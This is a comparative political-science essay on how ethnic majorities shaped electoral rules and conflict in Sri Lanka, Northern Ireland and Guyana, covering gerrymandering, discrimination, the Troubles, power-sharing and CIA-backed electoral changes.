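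Economic conditions made the competition more bitter. Among both Sinhalese and Tamils, the number of educated young people grew much faster than the number of jobs. In 1971, less than a year after Mrs Bandaranaike's government was elected, thousands of young Sinhalese joined an armed uprising against it. The rebels belonged to the Janatha Vimukthi Peramuna (JVP), a Marxist party, and the army killed several thousand people in suppressing them. These frustrations might have led to violence even if everyone in Sri Lanka had spoken one language.

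Outbidding explains the laws of the 1950s better than it explains the violence of the 1980s. When the pogrom began, the UNP held five-sixths of the seats in parliament and did not have to face a parliamentary election for another six years, because a referendum in December 1982 had extended parliament's term. The immediate causes were the ambush, the organised mobs and a state that failed to protect its citizens or helped to attack them. Armed groups then did much to prolong the war. The Tigers killed Tamil politicians who favoured negotiation, including the TULF's former leader in 1989, and in 1990 they expelled tens of thousands of Muslims from the north.

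### Chandra's objection

In *Ethnic Parties and Democratic Stability* (2005), Chandra argues that ethnic parties do not naturally lead to outbidding. Most voters have several ethnic identities, so a party that goes too far on one may lose supporters to a party that appeals to another, which gives it a reason to moderate. Outbidding theory leaves this out because it assumes that each voter has a single ethnic identity and that parties can only move towards or away from one extreme. Chandra bases her argument on India, where ethnic parties have often moved towards the centre. She gives institutions a decisive role, arguing that laws and policies that encourage several kinds of identity can sustain democracy and that those recognising only one make it less stable.

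In India, by comparison, the Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam, a party based among Tamil speakers in the south, wanted independence in the 1950s. But India had redrawn its states along linguistic lines in 1956, giving Tamil speakers a state of their own. It also kept English as an official language alongside Hindi. The party dropped its demand for independence in 1963, when parliament was about to ban separatist candidates, and won control of the state in 1967. It could then compete for votes on caste, prices and welfare as well as language.

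Sri Lanka had many of the same conditions. Sinhalese people differ by caste and religion, and those from the central hills once saw themselves as politically distinct from those on the coast. In the 1920s, leaders from the hills proposed a federation in which the hills would be a separate region. Bandaranaike himself supported federalism in 1926. Tamils also differed by caste and by region, between the north and the east.

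The political system gave parties little reason to use these differences. Ceylon had no powerful regional governments, so leaders from the hills had no government of their own to win. A single national decision on the official language put all Sinhala speakers on one side and almost all Tamil speakers on the other. Religion mostly reinforced this division, since nearly all Buddhists are Sinhalese and most Hindus are Tamil. The citizenship laws had also removed from the electorate many poor voters who might have joined Sinhalese workers in a party based on class. Sri Lanka did not meet Chandra's condition in the relationship between Sinhalese and Ceylon Tamils.

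Other minorities had more room to bargain. Most Moors speak Tamil as their first language but generally identify themselves by religion. Muslim politicians served in governments led by both Sinhalese parties. As Indian Tamils regained citizenship, their largest trade union, the Ceylon Workers' Congress, traded its members' support for places in government. Its leader, Savumiamoorthy Thondaman, joined the UNP cabinet in 1978 and remained a minister under presidents of both parties for most of the war. These groups were easier for the Sinhalese parties to work with because they didn't claim a large part of the island as a homeland. Even so, their experience supports Chandra's view that speakers of a minority language don't have to remain permanently in opposition.

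Her argument rests heavily on one country, however, India, which has also had violent separatist movements in Punjab and Kashmir. The Bharatiya Janata Party came first in the 2014, 2019 and 2024 national elections with very little Muslim support. Having several identities available may give parties a reason to moderate without ensuring that they do.

### The 2024 elections

Sinhalese nationalism could still win elections after the war. The Rajapaksa family had led the government in the final years of the fighting, and in 2020 their party swept the south on what the Tamil Guardian called a Sinhala nationalist platform. Two years later, Sri Lanka ran out of foreign currency and defaulted on its debts, and mass protests forced President Gotabaya Rajapaksa to resign.

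The National People's Power (NPP), an alliance led by the JVP, benefited most. It campaigned against corruption and the established political families. Its leader, Anura Kumara Dissanayake, became president in September 2024. In November, the NPP won 61.56 percent of the vote and 159 of the 225 seats in parliament, according to the Election Commission of Sri Lanka's *All Island Results* (2024). It came first in 21 of the 22 electoral districts. The Federal, an Indian news site, noted that no national party had led in Tamil areas for decades.

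The result in Jaffna was especially surprising. The JVP had opposed self-government for Tamil areas and had supported the final military campaign against the Tigers. The Daily Mirror's *NPP dominates Jaffna district, wins 3 seats* (2024) recalls that the NPP had won just 853 votes there in 2020. This time it won 80,830. The district results, as published by Virakesari, a Tamil-language newspaper, show both how much ground it gained and how far it was from a majority in the three mainly Tamil districts of the north and east. Its strongest Tamil rival was Ilankai Tamil Arasu Kadchi (ITAK), the old Federal Party:

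| District | NPP vote | ITAK vote | NPP seats | ITAK seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffna | 24.85% | 19.47% | 3 of 6 | 1 |
| Vanni | 20.37% | 15.17% | 2 of 6 | 1 |
| Batticaloa | 19.33% | 33.78% | 1 of 5 | 3 |

Three-quarters of Jaffna's voters chose someone other than the NPP. The six strongest Tamil lists split 53 percent of the vote. In 2020, ITAK had run together with several smaller parties that formed a separate alliance in 2024. If ITAK and that alliance had run together and kept all their votes, they would have come first in both Jaffna and Vanni.

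The electoral system then enlarged the NPP's lead. According to Numbers.lk's *Explained Sri Lankan Parliamentary Electoral System*, a list needs 5 percent of a district's vote to qualify for seats, and the leading list receives a bonus seat. In Jaffna, that left five seats for the six qualifying lists, which had 240,241 votes in total, or about 48,000 per seat. The NPP and ITAK each had enough votes for one seat. The other three went to the lists with the most votes left over, which were the NPP, the All Ceylon Tamil Congress and a local independent group. Without the bonus rule, the same votes would have given the NPP and ITAK two seats each.

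District totals can't show how individual Tamils voted, particularly in Vanni, which also has Muslim and Sinhalese voters. Alphonsus reports in *NPP makes inroads into Jaffna with ease* that three different parties led in Vanni's three divisions, all of which ITAK had won comfortably in 2020. In Jaffna, where nearly everyone is Tamil, tens of thousands of Tamils almost certainly voted for a party with a mainly Sinhalese leadership. All three of the party's members elected there were Tamils.

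Some of them may have wanted representatives in a government that was certain to win. Dissanayake received only about 7 percent of Jaffna's vote in September, when the presidency was still undecided, and his party's share more than tripled in the eight weeks after his victory. This fits Chandra's account of voters who look for a party with access to power. But many Tamils were also tired of their own parties' divisions and had suffered from the same economic crisis as everyone else.

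In the local elections of May 2025, the NPP's national vote share fell to about 43 percent, and Tamil parties, above all ITAK, regained the lead in most councils in the north. The NPP came third in the city of Jaffna. But turnout is lower in local elections, and some voters may have chosen a Tamil party to run their council without turning against the national government.

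## Northern Ireland and control of the rules by a lasting majority

In Sri Lanka, two parties competed for the majority's votes, but in Northern Ireland most Protestants supported a single party, the Ulster Unionist Party. It won every election to the regional parliament from 1921 until Britain suspended that parliament in 1972. The party had little reason to fear defeat, but it still changed the voting system, drew council boundaries in its favour and used public housing to preserve the advantage those boundaries gave it.

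Unionists want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists want it to join the rest of Ireland. Most unionists are Protestants, and most nationalists are Catholics. Many of the Protestant unionists have ancestors who came from Scotland and England in the seventeenth century. Religion is an ascriptive trait here because people inherit a Protestant or Catholic background, and their neighbours still recognise it after they stop going to church.

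### A border drawn around a majority

In 1920, the British government planned to give Ireland two parliaments, one in Dublin and one in Belfast. A cabinet committee under Walter Long proposed that the northern one govern all nine counties of Ulster, where about 56 percent of people were Protestants. According to History Ireland's *The Government of Ireland Act 1920*, the committee wanted Protestants and Catholics to be fairly evenly balanced in the new parliament.

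Unionist leaders rejected the plan for the same reason. Walker, in *Why no unionist MP voted for the creation of Northern Ireland*, writes that they calculated that nine counties would give them a majority of only two or three seats, and six a majority of at least ten. The government agreed to six, which RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, describes as the largest area that unionists felt confident of holding. This left the Protestants of Cavan, Donegal and Monaghan under the Dublin parliament, and put Fermanagh and Tyrone, which had small Catholic majorities, under the Belfast one. Preston (2022) reports that in the 1926 census, 33.5 percent of Northern Ireland's people were Catholics and 66.3 percent belonged to Protestant churches or other denominations.

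The choice of border therefore decided most of what later elections could decide. ARK, a research centre run by Queen's University Belfast and Ulster University, lists the number of seats the Unionist Party won at each election, out of 52:

| 1921 | 1925 | 1929 | 1933 | 1938 | 1945 | 1949 | 1953 | 1958 | 1962 | 1965 | 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32 | 37 | 36 | 39 | 33 | 37 | 38 | 36 | 34 | 36 | 34 |

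Nationalists and republicans won between 8 and 12 seats in each election. Often nobody thought it worthwhile to challenge the likely winner, and 33 of the 52 seats were uncontested in 1933.

### Abolishing proportional representation

The Unionist Party had its worst early result in 1925 because Protestants voted for other candidates, not because of Catholics. Northern Ireland then used the single transferable vote, a form of proportional representation in which voters rank candidates and each district elects several members. A Protestant could safely support the Labour Party or an independent unionist, because his vote would pass to another candidate if his first choice lost. Labour, independent unionists and a tenant farmers' candidate won a total of eight seats.

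In 1929, the government replaced this system with plurality voting in 48 single-member districts, leaving only the four university seats unchanged. Whyte (1983) reports in *How much discrimination was there under the unionist regime, 1921-68?* that the smaller parties fell from eight seats to four, although their share of the vote rose. Nationalists lost only one of their twelve seats. The historian Patrick Buckland found in government files that the official who drew the new districts had meant nationalists to keep all twelve.

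The change therefore protected the majority mainly from its own divisions. Where the two groups were close in size, a Protestant who disliked the government now risked letting a nationalist win if he voted for any other candidate. In safe Protestant districts he did not run that risk, but small parties found it much harder to win there.

In local elections, however, nationalists could win control of councils in the west. They and the republican party Sinn Féin had won Derry city, Fermanagh and Tyrone in 1920, under proportional representation. According to The Irish Story's *Revisiting the Northern Ireland Civil Rights Movement*, these councils were still declaring allegiance to the government in Dublin in mid-1922. That year the Unionist government abolished proportional representation for local elections. The British government delayed the law for two months, then gave way when Northern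 Ireland's prime minister, James Craig, threatened to resign.

The government also redrew many council boundaries in 1923. Unionists eventually took 13 councils that nationalists had won in 1920. Nationalists ended up with 11 of the 73 councils, and the largest of these, Newry, had only about 12,000 people.

Unionists could argue that the old boundaries needed changing, because some dated from the 1840s. Nationalists had also boycotted many elections in the 1920s. Whyte allows for both points by comparing the 1920 results with those of the 1930s and later, when nationalists were contesting every seat they could win. He also relies on Buckland's finding that local unionists virtually dictated the new boundaries in disputed areas, with the help of the Ministry of Home Affairs.

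### Voters and seats in Derry

The law also restricted who could vote for a council. With few exceptions, only the owner or tenant of a home and their spouse qualified, so lodgers and adults living with their parents had no vote. This excluded over a quarter of the people who could vote for the regional parliament. About 1.5 percent of electors had extra votes because they owned property. Britain abolished such rules for its local elections in 1945, but Northern Ireland kept them. Owners of business premises and university graduates also had a second vote in parliamentary elections until 1968.

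These rules hurt Catholics more because Catholics were poorer on average, but the rules also excluded many Protestants. A newspaper investigation in 1969 found only one council, Armagh, where equal voting rights alone might have ended unionist control. Ward boundaries had a much larger effect.

The best evidence comes from the *Cameron Report* of 1969. The commission that wrote it consisted of a Scottish judge, Lord Cameron, with one Protestant and one Catholic from Northern Ireland. It published these figures for Derry in 1967, to which the last column adds the number of voters for each seat:

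| Ward | Catholic voters | Other voters | Seats | Voters per seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2,530 | 3,946 | 8 Unionist | 810 |
| Waterside | 1,852 | 3,697 | 4 Unionist | 1,387 |
| South | 10,047 | 1,138 | 8 non-Unionist | 1,398 |
| Whole city | 14,429 | 8,781 | 12 Unionist, 8 non-Unionist | 1,161 |

Catholics were 62 percent of the voters, but Unionists held 60 percent of the seats. Nearly 70 percent of the Catholic voters lived in the South Ward, where most of their votes were not needed to win. The North Ward also had far more seats than its population justified. Even if the three wards had shared the 20 seats in proportion to their voters, Unionists would still have won about half.

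Cameron found similar results elsewhere in the west and south. The table below compares the Catholic share of adults in the 1961 census with the make-up of the elected councils in 1968:

| Council | Catholic share of adults | Unionist seats |
|---|---|---|
| Derry | 61.9% | 12 of 20 |
| Omagh (town) | 57.2% | 12 of 21 |
| Armagh (town) | 52.9% | 12 of 20 |
| Fermanagh (county) | 51.1% | 33 of 50 |
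| Dungannon (rural) | 49.5% | 13 of 19 |
| Dungannon (town) | 47.5% | 14 of 21 |
| Newry (town) | 81.1% | 6 of 18 |

Unionist representatives told the commission that wards reflected the value of property as well as population, since property owners paid local taxes. They also pointed out that British elections often turn a minority of votes into a majority of seats. Cameron replied that the central government by then paid about three-quarters of the cost of local services. More importantly, Derry had never had swings like those between Conservative and Labour, which let losing parties in Britain win later, so whoever drew Derry's wards had decided the result of every election that followed.

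### Houses and jobs

A council house tenant and the tenant's spouse each got a vote, so every new estate could affect the balance of a ward. Catholics in Derry's North Ward were only 1,416 voters short of equality. If the council had moved just over 700 Catholic couples there from the South Ward, it could have lost the ward and control of the city.

The council instead rehoused Catholics almost exclusively in the South Ward. It refused to extend the city boundary, although all its senior officials recommended doing so. Its building programme also declined. Omagh and Dungannon placed nearly all their Catholic tenants in their West Wards. Councils also delayed or refused planning permission for housing that might lose them votes. Until the 1960s, many nationalist councillors accepted a system in which each side allocated the houses in its own wards.

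Councils could also reward supporters with jobs, as politicians do in what Chandra calls a patronage-democracy. In October 1968, Catholics made up 30 percent of Derry's administrative, clerical and technical staff and held one of its ten best-paid posts. In Fermanagh, just over half the adults were Catholics, but Catholics held at most seven of about 75 jobs driving school buses. Newry's nationalist council employed very few Protestants.

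Across Northern Ireland, Catholics were most underrepresented in the best jobs. In 1951, they held about 40 percent of manual jobs with local councils but less than 12 percent of senior posts. They were 6 percent of senior civil servants in both 1927 and 1959. Whyte attributes part of the gap to Catholics' poorer schooling and to some Catholics' unwillingness to work for a state they opposed. But some who did join faced open discrimination. In the 1950s, the head of one ministry told Patrick Shea, a Catholic civil servant there, that he might not be promoted again because of his religion.

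The worst abuses took place where unionists were a local minority or had only a narrow majority. Whyte estimated that nearly three-quarters of the complaints came from an area in the west with less than a quarter of the population. He found no complaints about housing allocation in Belfast, which had a large Protestant majority. Unionists' weakness in the west gave them a motive to change the rules, which their safe majority in parliament allowed them to do.

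Unionists also worried about the longer term. Many told the commission that Catholics had more children, would eventually outnumber them, and would then take Northern Ireland out of the United Kingdom. The Irish state claimed the territory, and the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which wanted to unite Ireland by force, had attacked it repeatedly. A party could therefore be certain of winning the next election and still believe that a single later loss would be irreversible.

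### How much discrimination there was

The economist Graham Gudgin disputes how much discrimination Catholics faced. The Irish Times' *Trimble adviser queries claims Catholics faced discrimination* identifies him as an adviser to David Trimble, who led the Ulster Unionists. Gudgin (1999), in *Discrimination in Housing and Employment under the Stormont Administration*, points out that Catholics made up 26.1 percent of households in the 1971 census but occupied 30.7 percent of council homes. Twenty years later, after an independent body had taken over public housing, they were over-represented to a similar degree. He also estimates that public-sector discrimination deprived Catholics of fewer than 400 jobs, out of a Catholic workforce of about 250,000.

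These totals don't show whether councils met people's needs fairly. Catholics had larger families and were more likely to live in homes without hot water, a bath or an indoor toilet. A 1968 survey by the political scientist Richard Rose found no general bias against Catholics in housing, but among families with six or more children, Protestants were 12 percentage points more likely to live in public housing. In some western towns, a separate public body, the Housing Trust, built most of the houses for Catholics because the unionist councils built so few.

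There is little disagreement about the west. Gudgin accepts that a few councils there used housing to keep control, and he calls the government's failure to stop them inexcusable. He objects to treating those councils as typical and to the lack of attention to nationalist councils such as Newry, where only 3 of 161 employees were Protestants. *Northern Ireland*, an encyclopedia entry on the civil rights campaign, estimates that perhaps one-fifth of Catholics lived in gerrymandered areas.

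Whyte rejects both the claim that discrimination held the whole state together and the claim that it was trivial. He finds little sign that the government designed the parliamentary districts to hurt nationalists, but thinks it plainly designed many council wards to do so. That seems right, since the files record officials helping unionists keep control of Derry in 1936, when nationalists were close to winning a second ward.

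### The civil rights movement and the fall of Stormont

A permanent minority can't change such rules by winning an election. Catholic campaigners in the 1960s looked for support outside the regional parliament, known as Stormont. They asked for the same rights as people in the rest of the United Kingdom, rather than for a united Ireland. Their demands included equal votes in local elections, fair electoral boundaries and housing allocated by need. They also wanted the government to disband the B Specials, an all-Protestant reserve police force, and repeal the Special Powers Act, which allowed it to ban meetings and imprison people without trial.

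In June 1968, the rural council in Dungannon gave a house to an unmarried 19-year-old Protestant who worked for a unionist politician, while Catholic families in the area were waiting. Austin Currie, a nationalist member of parliament, occupied the house in protest, and the first civil rights marches followed.

On 5 October, marchers in Derry defied a government ban on part of their route. Police used batons on the crowd, including people who were trying to leave, and sprayed bystanders with water cannon. Cameron concluded that the ban had drawn many people who would otherwise have stayed home. Television pictures of the violence brought the movement far more support.

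Under pressure from London, Prime Minister Terence O'Neill announced a package of reforms that the University of Auckland calls modest. The Government of Northern Ireland's *A Commentary to Accompany the Cameron Report* (1969) dates them to November 1968. They included a points system for housing, an ombudsman for complaints and an appointed commission to replace Derry's council. In January 1969, a Protestant crowd attacked a student march at Burntollet Bridge, near Derry.

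The reforms split the Unionist Party. Ten of its 34 members elected in February 1969 opposed O'Neill. He resigned in April, days after persuading his party to accept equal votes in local elections. A year later, the preacher Ian Paisley, who had led protests against the civil rights movement, won O'Neill's old seat. Once the majority's party was divided over concessions, its leaders faced the kind of outbidding that had defeated compromises in Sri Lanka.

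In August 1969, a Protestant parade in Derry set off three days of fighting between police and Catholic residents. Riots spread to Belfast, where crowds burned hundreds of homes, most of them Catholic. Britain sent in troops. Republicans who thought the IRA had failed to defend Catholic areas formed the Provisional IRA in December, and it soon began a campaign of shootings and bombings. In August 1971, the government introduced internment without trial and at first used it only against suspected republicans.

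On 30 January 1972, a day known as Bloody Sunday, British soldiers fired on people at a march in Derry against internment. Thirteen died that day and another man died later. In March, the British government decided to take control of law and order, and the Unionist government resigned in protest. Britain suspended Northern Ireland's parliament and abolished it the next year.

### What exclusion does not explain

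The conflict, usually called the Troubles, lasted until the late 1990s. Malcolm Sutton's index of deaths lists 3,532 people killed between 1969 and 2001, about half of them civilians. Republican groups killed 2,058, loyalist groups (armed Protestants) killed 1,027, and British forces killed 363.

Political exclusion helps explain why Catholics marched in 1968, but it does not explain well when the killing began or why it continued. Catholics had been in opposition for 47 years, and the IRA had given up its previous campaign in 1962, partly because few Catholics supported it. Large-scale violence began after a government had started to make reforms. Cameron thought that disappointed hopes of reform had added to Catholic anger, and that protests in other countries had influenced the marchers.

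Deaths rose from 26 in 1970 to 171 in 1971 and 480 in 1972. Internment and the shootings in Derry brought the IRA many recruits. About nine-tenths of the conflict's deaths came after the Unionist government fell, when London ran Northern Ireland and had restored proportional representation for local elections. Unionists lost control of Derry's council in 1973, but the IRA was fighting to end British rule, which fairer councils did not do. Most nationalist voters supported the Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP), which opposed the IRA's violence.

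Exclusion from power also cannot directly explain killings by loyalists, since they came from the group that had held power. Many feared that Britain would abandon them or that the IRA would force them into a united Ireland.

### The 1998 Agreement

An attempt at power-sharing in 1974 lasted five months before a strike by Protestant workers brought it down. The Belfast (Good Friday) Agreement of 1998 created a new Assembly with rules that keep a majority from governing alone. Parties receive most ministries in proportion to their seats. A unionist and a nationalist normally lead the government together with equal powers, and neither can stay in office without the other.

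Members register as unionist, nationalist or other. Certain important decisions need either a majority of all members voting, including majorities of both unionists and nationalists, or 60 percent overall with at least 40 percent of each group. In an Assembly of 37 unionists, 35 nationalists and 18 others, the nationalists and others together hold 53 of the 90 seats, but they can't pass such a decision without some unionist votes. The others' votes count towards the total but not towards either group's minimum, so a party that rejects the division has less influence over these decisions.

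Gudgin complains that the Agreement treats Protestants as people who could not be trusted to govern even with a clear majority. The rules now protect unionists as well, but they also let one party deprive both sides of a government. Sinn Féin's withdrawal left Northern Ireland without a government from 2017 to 2020, and the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), the largest unionist party, blocked one from 2022 to 2024.

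The Agreement left one decision, whether to join a united Ireland, to a simple majority. Northern Ireland will leave the United Kingdom if more than half of those voting in a referendum choose a united Ireland and voters in the Republic agree. Group size therefore still matters for the issue that most divides the two sides.

### Whether the blocs have weakened

The 2021 census recorded more Catholics than Protestants for the first time. About 42 percent of people said they were Catholic, and 37 percent belonged to Protestant or other Christian churches. Counting non-religious people by the religion of their upbringing raises the figures to 45.7 and 43.5 percent. Neither group has a majority. America Magazine reports that most of those with no religion came from Protestant backgrounds.

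In May 2022, Sinn Féin became the first nationalist party to win the most seats in the Assembly. The result looked like a consequence of the census, but Sinn Féin won 27 seats, the same number as in 2017. It came first because the DUP fell from 28 seats to 25 after losing votes to a harder-line unionist party. The largest gains went to the Alliance Party, which draws support from both communities and takes no side on the Union:

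| Assembly members | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Unionist | 40 | 37 |
| Nationalist | 39 | 35 |
| Other | 11 | 18 |
| *of whom Alliance* | 8 | 17 |

The nationalist vote has not grown along with the Catholic population, as it should have if elections simply counted Catholics and Protestants. Sinn Féin and the SDLP together won about 40 percent of first-preference votes in 1998 and 38 percent in 2022. Alliance's share rose from 6.5 to 13.5 percent over the same period. But its growth may have slowed. In elections to the British parliament, where it can attract tactical votes, its share fell from 16.8 percent in 2019 to 15 percent in 2024.

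Surveys also find many people outside both blocs. For ARK's *Northern Ireland Life and Times survey 2025*, researchers questioned 1,244 adults between September and December that year. The results that ARK (2026) published show how closely political identity still follows religion:

| Identity | All | Catholic | Protestant | No religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unionist | 31% | 1% | 69% | 18% |
| Nationalist | 29% | 68% | 2% | 22% |
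| Neither | 34% | 24% | 25% | 54% |

About a quarter of Catholics and a similar share of Protestants reject both labels, but almost nobody adopts the other side's. Huber's measure of electoral distance, applied to these answers, gives 0.67 between the two groups. That is well above the distance between black and white Americans in 2020, although the American figure is based on votes rather than identity.

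The share of people who choose neither label is not growing steadily. It was 50 percent in the 2018 survey. BBC News' *Nearly half want NI to remain part of UK, survey suggests* reports that the nationalist share rose from 19 to 26 percent between 2020 and 2021, while the unionist share fell by three points to 32. In 2025, 28 percent of people aged 18 to 24 rejected both labels, compared with 33 percent of those aged 65 and over, although many of the youngest were undecided. Among people aged 25 to 34, nationalists outnumbered unionists by 34 to 21 percent.

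Unionists lost their majority partly because there are fewer Protestants, but nationalists haven't gained one, because some people from each background now support neither side. The two blocs are still very distinct. To replace them, Alliance would have to win over many people who still think of themselves as unionists or nationalists.

Opinion on a united Ireland has moved less than the census might suggest. The University of Liverpool's *Institute of Irish Studies Survey December 2025* (2025) reported that support had risen 5.6 percent since 2017 but had fallen slightly in the most recent year. In June 2026, the university's *Northern Ireland public opinion survey shows majority wish to remain in UK* (2026) reported that most of the 1,534 electors surveyed wanted to stay in the United Kingdom. Protestants are no longer a majority, so this result probably also depended on people from Catholic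 or non-religious backgrounds.

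## Guyana and the contest between two large blocs

When Northern Ireland was founded, Protestants outnumbered Catholics by about two to one, so unionists could expect to win elections. Guyana's two main groups were closer in size, and neither had a secure majority. Both had a real chance of governing, and each feared that the other would use power to make sure it never lost again.

Guyana, on the northern coast of South America, was the colony of British Guiana until 1966. Europeans brought the ancestors of the Afro-Guyanese there as slaves. After Britain abolished slavery in the 1830s, planters recruited the ancestors of the Indo-Guyanese from India as labourers. In the 1960 census, 48 percent of the population was Indo-Guyanese, 33 percent Afro-Guyanese and 12 percent of mixed ancestry. Most of the rest were Amerindians, the country's indigenous peoples. Many Indo-Guyanese worked on sugar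 estates or grew rice, while Afro-Guyanese more often lived in towns and held most police and civil service jobs.

### One party for both groups

The two groups at first voted for the same party. In 1950, Cheddi Jagan, an Indo-Guyanese dentist, and Forbes Burnham, an Afro-Guyanese lawyer, brought their followers together in the People's Progressive Party (PPP). In 1953, at the first election in which all adults could vote, the party won 18 of the 24 elected seats with 51 percent of the vote. Neither group was large enough to produce that result alone. Ethnicity may still have mattered to voters, since people from each group could see one of their own among the party's leaders.

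Britain suspected Jagan of communism and suspended the constitution less than six months later. The party split in 1955, mainly over leadership and ideology. At first each faction had prominent members from both groups. Both factions ran as the PPP in 1957. By then some campaigners were urging Indo-Guyanese to vote *apan jaat*, a Hindi phrase meaning roughly "your own kind". Burnham's faction won only three seats, all in the capital, Georgetown, and soon became the People's National Congress (PNC).

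| | Votes for Jagan's party | Seats | Votes for Burnham's party | Seats | All elected seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 48% | 9 | 26% | 3 | 14 |
| 1961 | 43% | 20 | 41% | 11 | 35 |
| 1964 | 46% | 24 | 41% | 22 | 53 |

Jagan's share of the vote was always close to the Indo-Guyanese share of the population. Burnham's share rose after his party absorbed a smaller party with Afro-Guyanese and mixed-ancestry supporters, and it was larger than the Afro-Guyanese population alone could account for. Most other votes in the 1960s went to the United Force, a conservative party led by the businessman Peter D'Aguiar. Voters' ancestry was the same as in 1953, but they now associated a separate party with each group.

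The 1961 election, held under plurality voting, gave the PPP nearly twice as many seats as the PNC for almost the same number of votes. The PPP contested only 29 of the 35 constituencies, so its vote total somewhat understates its support. Even so, the PNC and D'Aguiar's party together won 57 percent of the vote but only 15 of the 35 seats.

### The violence of 1962–64

In February 1962, Jagan introduced a budget whose tax increases fell mainly on Afro-Guyanese and people of mixed ancestry. A strike and riots followed, fire destroyed much of central Georgetown, and five people died. Jagan blamed the United States Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). *The Overthrow of Cheddi Jagan in British Guiana* (Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi, 2020), a study based on declassified documents, says he was probably wrong, because the American labour organisers who later worked with the opposition were not yet in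 the colony.

They were certainly involved the next year, when the Trades Union Council, whose members were mostly Afro-Guyanese, called a general strike against Jagan's government. American unions working with the CIA helped run the strike, and historians cited by Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi put the outside funding at about $800,000. During the strike, people bombed and set fire to government buildings, and British troops couldn't stop them. *British Guiana in the 1950s*, a chapter from a history of the American intervention, goes further and blames CIA-funded protests and strikes for the arson and murder from 1962 to 1964.

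The worst violence began in 1964 with a strike by a pro-Jagan union of sugar workers. The US State Department counted 19 deaths by 12 May and held Jagan's supporters responsible. Later that month, Afro-Guyanese crowds at Wismar, in a mining area up the Demerara River, burned Indo-Guyanese homes and drove out about 3,000 people. In July, an explosion on a launch carrying Afro-Guyanese passengers to the same area killed about 40. Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi put the year's toll at nearly 200 people murdered, 1,000 wounded and 15,000 forced from their homes. They cite police evidence of PNC violence going back to 1962, and violence by the PPP in return.

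### How proportional representation removed Jagan

The parties disagreed about the rules for the last election before independence. Jagan wanted to keep single-member constituencies and lower the voting age from 21 to 18, which would have helped him because the Indo-Guyanese population was younger. Burnham and D'Aguiar wanted proportional representation. Talks in London broke down over this in October 1962.

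President John F. Kennedy feared that British Guiana would become a second communist Cuba. The CIA believed that Jagan was a communist but had no evidence that Moscow controlled him. *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume XXXII, Dominican Republic; Cuba; Haiti; Guyana*, a collection of declassified records from the State Department's Office of the Historian, shows that on 30 June 1963 Britain proposed to delay independence, introduce proportional representation and support Jagan's opponents, and Kennedy agreed. In October, the Guianese leaders, still deadlocked, asked the British colonial secretary, Duncan Sandys, to decide for them, and Jagan did not know that Britain had already done so.

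The United States also gave both opposition parties money and campaign advisers and helped them register their supporters. It approved about $2.08 million for covert programmes in the colony between 1962 and 1968. The CIA also backed a new Indo-Guyanese party, the Justice Party, to take votes from Jagan. The CIA expected the party to win about 5 percent of the vote, but it won no seats.

In December 1964, Jagan's share of the vote rose by three points, but he lost office because the voting rules had changed. Under proportional representation, the PNC and the United Force won 29 of the 53 seats with 53 percent of the vote, a smaller share than in 1961, and formed a coalition under Burnham. The coalition represented more voters than Jagan's government had, and proportional representation can be defended on that ground. But Britain and the United States chose the system because they expected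 it to defeat Jagan, and it produced a government in which the largest ethnic group was almost unrepresented.

### Why each side feared the other

The American consul general, Delmar Carlson, reported that in one district after another, the PPP's vote roughly equalled the number of registered Indo-Guyanese voters. In a telegram summarised in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the election, he attributed this to "fear and distrust of African-led government", which he said PPP propaganda and the violence had encouraged. The Justice Party's leader had offered Indo-Guyanese voters a share in a government that he said was certain to exclude the PPP, and they turned him down. On Chandra's patronage theory, we would expect more interest in that offer. However, the PPP still had a real chance of winning, and Carlson was not neutral, since his government wanted Jagan to lose.

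Independence made the fear worse, because British troops and officials would leave and the winning party would control the police, a new army and the electoral rules. Suppose two parties each have an even chance of winning an election. If both expect later elections to be fair, the loser can try again after a few years in opposition. But if a party expects its rival to rig every later election, it will expect a single loss to be permanent. It then has a reason to rig the rules first, even if it would have accepted fair elections against a rival it trusted. Any step it takes to protect itself also gives the other party more reason for fear.

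This argument is an inference, but Burnham's statements fit much of it. In November 1965, he said privately that he wanted large numbers of West Indians of African descent to settle in Guyana before the 1968 election. According to Helms (1965), in *Memorandum From the Deputy Director for Operations of the Central Intelligence Agency*, Burnham thought that only this immigration would keep Jagan from returning to power with Indo-Guyanese support. Burnham also had reason to expect his electoral position to weaken, because many young Indo-Guyanese would soon be old enough to vote. Carlson had predicted a year earlier that Burnham might seek independence "in order to tamper with the electoral system".

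### Elections the PNC could not lose

The immigration plan came to little, and Burnham turned to the voters' list. In April 1968, he told American representatives that he would run the election so that the PNC won an absolute majority and no longer needed D'Aguiar. He planned to register PNC supporters aged 17 to 20, although the voting age was still 21, and to get the remaining votes he needed from Guyanese abroad. Carlson thought this was wishful thinking, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum Prepared for the 303 Committee*, a report to the White House group that approved covert operations.

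The PNC won 30 of the 53 seats in December 1968. *The December 1968 Electoral Fraud* points out that the voters' list had grown by 21 percent in four years, after growing by only 19 percent in the previous eleven. The PNC also won 94 percent of the overseas vote. The United States had advised Burnham against using fraudulent absentee ballots but did not try to stop him.

The American embassy's forecast for 1973 gives a rough idea of how much of the PNC's vote was genuine. In the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 1032 From the Embassy in Guyana to the Department of State*, diplomats divided the party's expected share into four parts:

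| Source of votes | Expected addition to the PNC's share |
|---|---|
| Afro-Guyanese voters | 30 points |
| Voters from other groups | 7–10 points |
| Rigging within Guyana | 15–20 points |
| Overseas votes | 5 points |

By this estimate, the party's real support at home was about 40 percent, almost the same as in 1964. The embassy expected the PNC to keep up some pretence of a fair election. Instead, the army held the ballot boxes at its headquarters for about ten hours before the count, and the PNC claimed 70 percent of the vote, which gave it more than the two-thirds of seats it needed to amend the constitution. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram 1062 From the Embassy in Guyana to the Department of State* calls the election "blatantly fraudulent" but adds that Washington should perhaps not be too disturbed, because Jagan was still out of power.

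Burnham died in 1985. His successor, Desmond Hoyte, claimed 78.5 percent of the vote in the election that December. Under foreign pressure, Hoyte later agreed to a new voters' list and to counting votes at the polling stations. In the October 1992 election, with international observers present, the PNC's share fell to about 42 percent, and Jagan became president with nearly 54 percent.

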